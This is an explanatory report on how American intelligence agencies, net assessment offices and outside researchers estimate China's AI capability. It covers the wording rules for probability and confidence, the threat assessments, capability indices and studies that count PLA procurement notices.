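# How intelligence agencies and net assessment offices estimate foreign AI capability

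## Intelligence estimates, net assessments and the difficulty of measuring AI

Governments employ analysts to judge what other countries' armed forces, weapons and industries can do. Since about 2018 those analysts have also had to judge foreign artificial intelligence (AI): how capable a rival's models are, whether its soldiers and hackers use them, and how many advanced chips it has for training them. Most of their findings are secret. The material governments publish is mostly American and mostly concerns China. It consists of short unclassified reports, testimony to legislatures, some test results, and the rules analysts must follow when writing.

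In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts inside ODNI, merges the agencies' views into one text. It has linked intelligence officers and policymakers since 1979, according to ODNI's page about the council, *Who We Are*. Its chief product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which is usually secret. The official description, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council*, calls these estimates the agencies' "authoritative written judgments". The council also coordinates the Annual Threat Assessment, the agencies' unclassified yearly report to Congress, which is the source of much of what outsiders know about the official view of Chinese AI.

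The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) says it manages intelligence analysis across the Department of Defense and projects the threat from future generations of foreign weapons. The Office of Net Assessment, also in the Pentagon, is far smaller, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The office usually dates itself to 1973, though Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010) traces it to a Pentagon directive of December 1971. President Nixon ordered a series of national net assessments in March 1973 through the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973). Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent two decades at the RAND Corporation,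 a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, became the office's director that October and stayed until 2015. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and restored it in reduced form that October.

### One question, three kinds of answer

An intelligence estimate is a judgment by intelligence analysts about a foreign state's capabilities or intentions, stated with a probability or a level of confidence. In a technical evaluation, testers obtain a particular model, set it tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. A net assessment compares the strengths, weaknesses and trends of two or more sides, including one's own, to judge the balance between them.

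An intelligence estimate might conclude, to take two invented examples, that Chinese developers will probably match today's best American model within a year, or that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is unlikely to trust language models with targeting before 2030. The advantage of an estimate is that analysts can draw on intercepted messages and human sources as well as public papers, so they can address Chinese leaders' intentions and programmes that nobody outside China can test. Such an estimate is meant to cover only China, but in practice comparisons with the United States still appear. The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) Annual Threat Assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and refers to the "leading position of the U.S." It ranks the two countries without estimating the gap between them, and the agencies published no study of the American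 side to support the ranking.

An evaluator might download a Chinese model and run it and an American model on the same few hundred programming, mathematics or hacking problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does so for the British government. Other people with the same models and problems can repeat such a test, but not a secret estimate. The result applies only to the models and problems tested and the way the evaluator ran them. It does not cover models that a company has not released, and a high score is not evidence that any military headquarters uses the model.

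A net assessor would want to change the minister's question to how good China's AI is compared with America's, for which purpose, and whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The Department of Defense directive *Director of Net Assessment* (2009) defines net assessment as "comparative analysis of military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern the relative military capability of nations. Bracken's *Net Assessment* (2006) explains the name by analogy with net profit. Just as a firm subtracts costs from revenue, the assessor sets the actions of one side ("Blue", the United States) against those of the other ("Red") and looks at the result.

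Skypek says the office's method has four parts: long-term trends, doctrine (how each side means to use its forces), asymmetries (areas where one side has an advantage) and scenarios, which the office explores in wargames with a Red team, a Blue team and a Control team that referees. For AI, an assessor might plot the lag in months between the best American and Chinese models over several years, then ask how each country's officers plan to use such systems. An American lead in chips alongside a Chinese lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would count as an asymmetry. A wargame might then put both sides into a crisis over Taiwan. The office produces a diagnosis and leaves the choice of policy to others. Skypek contrasts this method with that of "bean counters", who predict outcomes mainly from the size of each force, and cites Marshall's favourite counterexample, the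 German defeat of the French and British in 1940. The German army was outnumbered overall but won because it had found better ways to use what it had.

The method does not fit AI perfectly. The office's scenarios typically look twenty to twenty-five years ahead, and Bracken counts this long view among its strengths. For example, China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, although the change in any one year looked small. Leading AI models change noticeably within months, and there is no twenty-year trend for today's kind of model. An assessor would have to rely on things that change more slowly, such as chip production, electricity supply and the number of trained engineers.

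The bigger obstacle is a lack of knowledge about one's own side. Bracken recounts how RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States. A very small number of intelligence officers knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. In that case the government held the missing fact about its adversary, whereas with AI the missing facts are often about one's own side and held by private companies: which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have trained but not released, how much compute (processing power) the training took, and how much the models speed up the companies' own research. Under the 2009 directive, the director was to support a library that included "friendly force data" and could obtain reports within the Pentagon and talk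 to members of the public, but the directive does not require companies to hand over any information. An assessor without the companies' data might compare China's best public model with an American one that its maker has already surpassed in private, and so underrate the American lead. Hidden Chinese models would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts have long argued about how to word estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent imagined an officer reporting on a photographic reconnaissance flight. The officer points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is a fact. He says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which is an inference. He also says it is "possible" that its owners will enlarge it and make it part of their system of strategic bases, which is a guess about the future. An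 analyst of Chinese AI similarly starts with a model's test score, infers how the PLA uses the model now, and then guesses what the PLA will do with it next.

American analysts now have a fixed scale for such phrases. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, pairs seven bands of probability with two sets of terms, and analysts who mix the sets must say so in a disclaimer.

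| Probability | Usual term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the probability assigned to the event. Confidence depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the reasoning is and how well the analyst understands the topic. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst asked whether a Chinese laboratory has a secret model better than its public ones might also answer "roughly even chance", but from near-total ignorance, and should then report low confidence.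 To keep the two distinct, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, though. In 2019 researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, illustrated this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because poor grounds cannot justify near certainty. The researchers also complained that the agencies had never settled what the confidence levels mean. Most used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed on the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question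 or the risk of deception. Most papers seemed to end up at "moderate" by default.

The probability words may also be looser in practice than the table suggests. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" simply because the words worked better than percentages. The words probably come closest to their official meaning in formal reports that many agencies have to agree on, such as the Annual Threat Assessment, but outsiders cannot check this.

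### "Almost certainly": a judgment from 2025

The agencies wrote in the March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030", as quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. On the official scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99%, which here applies to China having such a strategy, not to the strategy succeeding.

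The adverb modifies "has". The analysts were nearly sure that a strategy exists and that its purpose is to displace the United States. They gave no odds of success, so a reader could fully accept their judgment and put China's chance of reaching the goal at 10% or at 60%. The sentence also doesn't describe the current quality of Chinese AI, and it would be just as true if Chinese models were five years behind American ones as if they were level. The existence of a national plan is also among the easier things to be sure about, because Beijing had publicly announced its 2030 goal years earlier. "Influential" is a loose word, since a country could gain that influence by giving away models that are good enough for most of the world to build on, without ever having the best one.

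Elsewhere in the same report, the analysts judged that the PLA "probably is making steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would use to seize Taiwan. On the scale, "probably" means a likelihood of 55–80%. The analysts therefore used a weaker term for progress towards a military capability than for a plan, which is roughly what the available evidence would lead one to expect.

This distinction is easily lost in retelling. Dawn's summary put the AI goal in the same sentence as things China can already do, such as hitting the United States with conventional weapons and compromising US infrastructure through cyberattacks. A hurried reader could conclude that the agencies had rated China's AI as highly as its missiles.

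### Four things an estimate can be about

"AI capability" can mean inputs, model performance, adoption by the armed forces or results in operations, and the evidence for each is different.

The inputs to AI development include advanced chips, electricity, engineers, data and money. In the 2026 threat assessment, the agencies described China's position mostly in terms of such inputs, citing its "sizeable talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding" and growing partnerships abroad. Analysts can count some inputs using trade records and budgets, but they cannot easily tell how well a country turns them into working systems, since two laboratories with the same chips can produce models of very different quality. Money may also go to the wrong places. Bracken notes that Soviet weapons design bureaus with political clout got a disproportionate share of defence capital, and that Western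 analysts misjudged Soviet strategy when they read a carefully optimised plan into the resulting weapons programmes.

A model's performance is what it can do when tested, and technical evaluations are the best evidence of it. Adoption is whether the armed forces have bought the systems, connected them to their own data, trained people to use them and come to rely on them. Contracts and military exercises offer some clues about this. Results are what happens when a force uses AI against an opponent, such as how many drones it shoots down or networks it breaks into.

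A country can be strong in one of these and weak in another. According to Defense One (2026), the 2025 threat assessment expressed more concern about Russia's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, than about its deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio and video). Few people would rank Russia near the top in building AI models. An analyst who looked only at its chips or its models' test scores would have missed its army's use of AI.

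Weapons are easier to quantify than AI. In the 2026 threat assessment, the agencies put the number of missiles threatening the American homeland at more than 3,000 and projected more than 16,000 by 2035. They counted 42 icebreakers in Russia's Arctic fleet, eight of them nuclear-powered, and estimated al-Qaida's membership at 15,000 to 28,000. In the section on AI, the only number about China is a date, 2030. Secrecy can't fully explain the lack of figures on AI, because al-Qaida also hides its members.

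AI capability is hard to measure partly because a trained model is software. Missiles come out of factories and need launchers, and their makers have to test them in flights that foreign sensors can follow. A country's stock of missiles also determines how many it can fire. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the number of copies is a poor measure of a country's strength. The practical limit is the compute available to run the copies. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show which programs are running inside.

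A model also has no single fixed level of ability. The same model can solve harder problems when its users give it more computing time, better tools or better instructions, and a tester who sets it up badly will score it too low. Estimates of AI capability also go out of date faster than missile counts, which are still roughly right a year later, because last year's best model may already be well behind. Analysts often have no separate military item to count, since the same model can help a student write a program and help a military hacking unit write an attack.

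Software is easier to study than missiles in one respect. When a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, foreign governments can download it and test it for as long as they like, which they could seldom do with a Soviet missile. But the tests cover only what the company chose to release on that date. Governments still have to estimate whether the company has a better model in reserve and whether the PLA runs a modified copy.

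## 2018 to 2021: judging China's AI from plans and speeches

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and foreign officials have judged Chinese AI against those dates ever since.

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the goals in English. By 2020 China's AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels". By 2025 some of it was to lead the world, and by 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030. Its targets for related industries on the same dates were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan. It set no test for "world-leading" or "primary innovation center". Analysts could therefore check whether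 the industry had grown to the planned size, but not whether China had reached the goal that worried foreigners.

Even the monetary target is hard to check. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, calculated that the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years. That holds only if the State Council was counting the same companies as the market research firm whose estimate he used for 2017, and he could not be sure it was. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020. It contained some concrete metrics for progress, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation*, and covered particular products such as connected cars and service robots.

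A plan is good evidence of what a government wants, weaker evidence of what it will fund, and weaker still of what the country's engineers can build. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* calls a top-level plan "no guarantor of success" but adds that State Council papers usually prompt local governments and companies to act quickly. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, so the plan partly recorded work already under way. Ding pointed out that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests under the plan's name.

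The State Council's own assessment, included in the document, gives some evidence of capability. The Council claimed that China led the world in voice and visual recognition and ranked second in papers and patents. It also admitted "a gap" with developed countries and a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Drafters seeking money for a programme have a reason to stress weaknesses, but these were specific, and foreign researchers soon found some of the same ones.

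### What American officials wrote

In May 2017, before the plan came out, the American agencies wrote in their threat assessment, printed in the U.S. Senate's hearing record, that "the United States leads AI research globally" while foreign state research was growing. They gave no figures for either claim. They added that foreign governments cited AI in their science strategies or had planned specific efforts, so the agencies were already relying on plans as evidence.

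The 2018 assessment was vaguer, with statements about AI and emerging technologies that could apply to almost any country. Code and Dagger's *What Worries America, Besides Russia* picked out its main sentence on AI, which said that the spread of AI "is likely to prompt new national security concerns". Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* quoted the agencies' warning that emerging technologies would let adversaries build weapons that can "strike farther, faster, and harder".

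ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019) has a separate paragraph on AI. In it, the agencies expected a "global race" in AI to speed up the development of highly capable systems for particular tasks, and they worried that several such systems might interact in unexpected ways. The paragraph does not mention China. ODNI wrote in the chapter's introduction that "the overall US lead in science and technology (S&T) shrinks", but did not say how large the lead was or how fast it was shrinking. The firmest judgment about AI, in the section on elections, was that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" (a likelihood of 55–80%).

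In the same document, the agencies were more specific when they had more evidence. They judged that China could launch a cyberattack on American infrastructure that would disrupt, for example, a natural gas pipeline "for days to weeks". That judgment specifies a target, an effect and a duration, so events could prove it wrong. It is hard to think of any event in 2019 or 2020 that would have done the same for the AI paragraph.

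ODNI published no unclassified assessment in 2020. In April 2021 it wrote that American leadership in emerging technologies was "increasingly challenged, primarily by China", now naming the challenger but still giving no measure. The Pentagon's China Military Power Report of that year noted that the PLA had added a goal for 2027 of speeding up "intelligentization", its word for building AI into weapons and command, alongside older kinds of modernisation. The report again described China's plans without assessing how well any of its military AI systems worked.

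The agencies were also studying China in secret. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2018), Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said that they were running "intensive studies" of the country at Defense Secretary James Mattis's request. Coats had promised a senator a "very, very deep dive" into what China was doing and planning. The secret studies may have contained the measures that the public assessments lacked. It is also possible that nobody had a good measure, since there was no agreed way to measure a country's AI at the time.

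### An early index

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), written outside government, was one of the first public attempts to quantify China's AI capability. Its "AI Potential Index" runs from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean that one country controlled all the world's AI. Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each, he looked for figures that existed for both China and the United States and expressed them as shares of the world total.

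| Driver | Measures used | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015): 4% against 50%. Financing of makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip (2017): 7.6% against 42.4% | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts: 13.1% against 26.2%. Presentations at a leading AI conference (2015): 20.5% against 48.4% | 16.8 | 37.3 |
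| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017): 23% against 42%. Investment (2012–2016): 6.6% against 43.4%. Start-up funding (2017): 48% against 38% | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

Ding averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. China scored about half as high as the United States.

Ding then used the index to test a popular argument. Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, held that data mattered most and that China's lead in it would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. Ding asked how much weight data would need, relative to each other driver, for the two countries' scores to be equal. If *w* is the weight on data and the other weights are 1, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which gives *w* of about 5.2. (Ding wrote "over four times".) So anyone who thought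 China was already ahead because of its data had to believe that data mattered about five times as much as each other driver, such as chips or researchers. This is a good use of an index because it makes a general argument specific enough to dispute.

The choice of measures matters more than the weights, and two substitutions using numbers from Ding's own study remove the two-to-one American lead. Ding gives each country's share of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2017: 31.8% for China and 33.6% for the United States. If that share replaces the two hardware measures, China's score rises to 24 and America's falls to 29. If 2017 start-up funding is also used as the only commercial measure, China scores 29.2 and the United States 28.6.

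Ding's choices were better than these. He noted that conventional supercomputers might matter less than machines designed for AI, and China's share of start-up funding had been only 11.3% a year earlier, so a single year is a poor guide. But a reader who saw only "17 against 33" would not know how much those numbers depended on such choices. The sources also gave different figures for investment in Chinese AI companies, $2.6 billion in one and $9.6 billion in another, though they may not have covered the same years.

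Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in GPUs, the chips best suited to training AI models, while none of the ten largest Chinese ones did. This was his most useful finding about hardware, but the index left it out. It instead counted all semiconductors, most of which have little to do with AI, and the financing of FPGA makers.

Ding called his index a "rough-guess measure" and warned readers against taking the exact numbers seriously. The index measured shares of the world's inputs and output, and nobody had tested a Chinese system against an American one. Axios nevertheless reported China's half share as a difference in quality, under the headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown", which his evidence does support.

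Later indices have the same problem. Li and Yin (2025) scored the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4, using seven dimensions, fixed upper and lower bounds for each indicator, and weights based partly on expert opinion. China's score went from about 52% of the American score in Ding's index to 87% in theirs. Some of that rise is surely real progress, but the two indices count such different things that nobody can say how much. Ding later argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that analysts should look less at who invents new AI and more at how widely a country's businesses adopt it. He thought China was doing poorly on adoption.

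### Asking people in China

Gregory Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 for *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which CNAS published in February 2019. He met officials, military researchers and company executives, and also read Chinese documents. He reported that Chinese leaders saw being at the forefront of AI as critical to future military and economic power. He also reported that Chinese experts considered their country weak in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors.

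Talent and chips also appear in the State Council's list of weaknesses and in Ding's figures. This agreement is some evidence that the weaknesses were real, because Ding's market data did not come from Chinese officials' opinions. Allen also learned things that no index would show, such as that Chinese officials worried about an arms race but still expected armies to use more AI.

The drawback is that people who speak at conferences have interests that affect what they say. Allen cited a 2018 speech in which Zeng Yi, an executive at the large Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. The speech is decent evidence of the firm's ambitions but weak evidence of what it could build at the time. An intelligence agency might have checked the speech against intercepted messages or a source inside the company, but Allen could only compare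 it with other things that people had said or written.

### The House review of the agencies

In May 2019 the House Intelligence Committee began examining how well the agencies were covering China. Its staff spent hundreds of hours interviewing intelligence officers, read thousands of assessments and visited more than a dozen parts of the intelligence system. The committee released a censored summary of its report, *The China Deep Dive*, in September 2020. The report's central finding was that the agencies had "not sufficiently adapted" to a world increasingly shaped by China. The committee blamed two decades of prioritizing counterterrorism, during which the agencies' ability to study major powers had withered.

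Redactions in the public text make it hard to tell exactly how bad things were. One finding reads "There is [redacted] familiarity and expertise on China issues". Another is about how security clearance rules affect people with expertise on China, but the effect itself is redacted. The committee made 36 public recommendations and more than 100 secret ones.

The surviving passages on open sources are clearer. The committee found the agencies "struggling to adapt" to the growing amount of data that anyone can get or buy, and expected open-source intelligence to become "increasingly indispensable" to their analysis. It wanted an outside body to review how the agencies manage such work. Open sources mattered particularly for AI because much of the evidence is in papers, company records and published software. The government's Open Source Center had long translated foreign media, but Cheng (2020)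 complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that outside researchers could by then read its material only on government-approved computers.

Two of the recommendations addressed the central problem in assessing AI. The committee asked the National Intelligence Council to prioritise the questions that mattered most to policymakers, "not necessarily those questions" that the agencies could answer with high confidence. For AI, that meant asking how good China's systems were as well as whether China had a strategy, though in 2020 the agencies could probably have answered the first question only with low confidence. The committee also wanted the agencies to hire more technologists and let them specialise narrowly without harming their chances of promotion.

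The committee's own public evidence on AI was thin. To support its statement that American leadership in AI was "no longer assured", it pointed to more than a dozen Chinese AI companies worth over a billion dollars each, hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras, and exports of surveillance products to over 60 countries. It cited magazines, newspapers and a think tank for these figures. They show that Chinese police were using AI to watch people on a huge scale, but they don't compare Chinese research with American research.

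The agencies shifted towards China over the following year, though it is unclear how much of this the House review caused. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, who had succeeded Coats, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had moved resources within the $85 billion intelligence budget to increase the focus on China. In October 2021 CIA Director William Burns created a China Mission Center and another centre whose work included foreign technology.

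### The Commission's ten-year forecast

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, said that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change".

The Commission had better access than Ding or Allen. Its staff met hundreds of people from companies, universities and government and received what its executive director called "countless briefings—classified and unclassified". Readers cannot tell which of those briefings supported the forecast, and the commissioners gave it no probability. Saying that China has what it takes to overtake the United States is weaker than saying that it probably will, and the condition about trends weakens the forecast further.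 The Commission was also recommending large increases in American spending on AI, which a close race would help to justify, so there is reason to want the evidence behind the forecast even though it may be right.

The Commission mostly recommended that intelligence agencies use AI themselves, including on open sources, and give their science and technology leaders more authority. Later proposals for studying foreign technology were more specific. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded after the Commission closed, called for a dedicated open-source organisation and a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center to gather economic, financial and technological intelligence.

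The ten years end in 2031, so the forecast is not yet settled. Chinese models have come much closer to American ones in quality but have not taken a lasting lead. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) estimated in May 2025 that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind, and judged China unlikely to gain a lasting lead over the United States on Beijing's timetable. According to China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, the gap between the two countries' best models was 2.7% on Arena, a public ranking, by March 2026. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, although that comparison leaves out much Chinese state funding.

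China already leads on other measures in the same summary. It holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The commissioners never specified what would count as surpassing the United States, so in 2031 both sides of the argument will probably be able to cite a measure that supports their position.

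## Papers, patents and procurement notices as evidence

Researchers outside government began to count what the PLA bought and read what its engineers wrote while officials were judging Chinese AI mainly by plans and speeches. The PLA publishes requests for bids and notices of contracts, much as Western armies do. Its academies publish journals, and its suppliers file patents and advertise their products. A contract is better evidence than a plan because somebody has agreed to pay.

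The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, has done much of this work in public. Intelligence agencies presumably keep similar collections and can compare them with intercepted messages, but they have not published their own counts.

### From a notice to a number

Analysts start by collecting documents and saving copies before the originals disappear. Different types of document support different conclusions. A request for bids is evidence that some unit wants a product, and an award notice is evidence that it chose a supplier. Neither proves that the product arrived or works.

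Translation is another difficulty. The Chinese word for "learning" appears in "machine learning" but also in notices about military education. "Intelligent" can describe a drone that navigates by itself or a slightly improved welding machine. So analysts usually search for keywords first, then have a person or a language model decide which results concern AI.

Analysts then link each procurement notice to the unit that paid, the company that won the contract, and that company's owner. Assigning subsidiaries to their parent companies also changes the counts. In one CSET dataset, it reduced the number of organisations with at least two contracts from 439 to 338. Analysts link papers to their authors' employers and patents to their holders in much the same way. How to link papers to patents is still unsettled, and CSET published a report on it in September 2026, *Creating ATLAS*, based on a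 roundtable of experts.

Finally, analysts extrapolate from the published documents to everything the PLA has not published, and this step introduces most of the uncertainty.

### How 343 contracts became $1.6 billion

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) worked through all of these steps. They collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to complete combat drones.

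The researchers searched these notices for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and got 523 hits. After reading them, they discarded 180, leaving 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy (1.9% of the total). Their broad definition included off-the-shelf drones and intelligent weather monitoring but not drone wing parts or automatic drilling equipment.

To estimate yearly spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues started with China's official defence budget for 2021, $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with detailed figures, the PLA spent 41% of its budget on equipment. Assuming the same share, it would spend about $86 billion on equipment in 2021, and 1.9% of that is $1.6 billion. They called this a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and because much of the money for a new technology goes to research instead of purchases.

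The assumption that moves the result most is that AI's share of the money equals its share of the notices. The 1.9% is a share of contracts by number, so a $1,300 alarm counts as much as a warship would. Suppose that the average AI contract is worth *r* times as much as the average contract for anything else. The estimate then becomes

$86 billion × 343*r* / (343*r* + 18,011),

where 18,011 is the number of contracts unrelated to AI. With *r* = 1 this gives the published $1.6 billion. If AI contracts are typically half the size of others, it gives $0.8 billion, and if they are a tenth of the size, $0.16 billion. Other choices matter less:

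| Change to the calculation | AI share of contracts | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| Leave out the 121 contracts for vehicles, mostly drones | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| Keep all 523 keyword hits | 2.8% | $2.5 billion |
| Use only contracts from the PLA's five service branches | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |
| Assume AI contracts are a tenth the size of others | 1.9% | $0.16 billion |

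*r* may be well below 1 for the equipment budget as a whole, because the $86 billion also has to pay for ships, aircraft and missiles, while the largest AI contract with a published price was worth $3 million and the average was about $240,000. But some of those ships and missiles contain AI that no public notice mentions, and nobody outside the PLA can work out which effect is larger. The $1.6 billion is therefore a rough guess at the order of magnitude, and it isn't a floor because it could be too high.

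Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price, and those prices total $49 million. (The report also gives this sum as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a mistake for about 350 million.) If the unpriced contracts were of average size and the PLA bought at the same rate all year, the total would be around $120 million. So more than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion doesn't appear in any AI contract the researchers found.

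The $86 billion is the PLA's equipment budget, but the service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. State-owned defence companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest. A missile-maker's purchase of software for its own factory is not representative of how the PLA divides its budget.

Fedasiuk and colleagues judged Chinese spending on military AI to be "likely on par" with that of the American military. They put the Chinese figure between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion. The upper figure came from an earlier CSET study, which had put Chinese defence-related AI research at no more than about $2.7 billion in 2018. For the American side, they cited estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese count includes autonomous vehicles, so it should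 be compared with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On these figures China was probably spending somewhat less, at least at market exchange rates, which understate what a yuan buys in China.

The contracts are more useful as evidence of what the PLA wanted AI for. Of the 343 contracts, 35% were for vehicles, 18% for intelligence and surveillance, 11% for maintenance and logistics, and 8% for information and electronic warfare. But these classifications are uncertain. When the researchers had a language-model tool sort the contracts, it agreed with them half the time at first, and 62% of the time after one of them reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels.

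Counts can also mislead when publication habits differ. The air force awarded ten public AI contracts, compared with 58 for the ground force, and the researchers concluded that it seemed much less interested in AI. But the air force published only 199 equipment contracts of any kind. AI made up 5% of them, which is the average for the five branches, so the low count may mean only that the air force publishes less.

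### Larger counts in 2025 and 2026

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for candidate notices with one set of keywords and checked the project titles against another. A small OpenAI model then judged each notice, and a person decided the cases where the keywords and the model disagreed. Some of the title keywords were very broad, including "data", "server" and "experiment", so the results depended heavily on the model's judgment.

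The 2,090 notices with prices totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is close to the 2020 average. The PLA was still publishing small contracts, but more of them. The researchers found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They reported a 16% increase, although their counts work out to 20%. They could not compare the early months because they were missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023. Their totals are not comparable with the 343 contracts from 2020 because the researchers used far more keywords and a different definition.

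The study examined suppliers, a subject well suited to award notices. It found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Yet 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. An analyst can fairly conclude that the PLA buys AI from many young private firms but does not depend on them for most of it. The private share may be too high because the study relied on companies' own statements about their ownership. As in the 2021 study, the researchers warned that public notices cover only part of what the PLA buys.

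Estimates of AI's share of PLA procurement have little meaning without the search terms behind them. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders with two Chinese keywords, translated as "smart" and "intelligence", in a collection of more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020. That is 0.2% of the records, compared with 1.9% of contracts in the 2021 study. Datenna, which sells data on China, also searched a different mix of documents, so the roughly tenfold gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of keywords.

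In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests for proposals rather than contract awards. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. The requests are more specific than anything in the plans and speeches. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, and ways to find American ships and submarines.

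Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign of experimentation and prototyping, which seems right, though one would expect the same pattern if the PLA kept its big programmes secret. They did not count requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The gap between the 9,000 requests and the 2,857 awards does not show that most projects failed, because a unit can post the same request twice or sign a contract without announcing it.

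### A dataset of American destroyers

In August 2023 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a dataset called *Zhousidun* on Roboflow, a website where people share data for training image-recognition models. The name means "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for Aegis, the American navy's air and missile defence system. The dataset held 608 images, mostly of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with some of Japanese, South Korean and other ships. Someone had drawn boxes around the radars and missile launchers on each ship.

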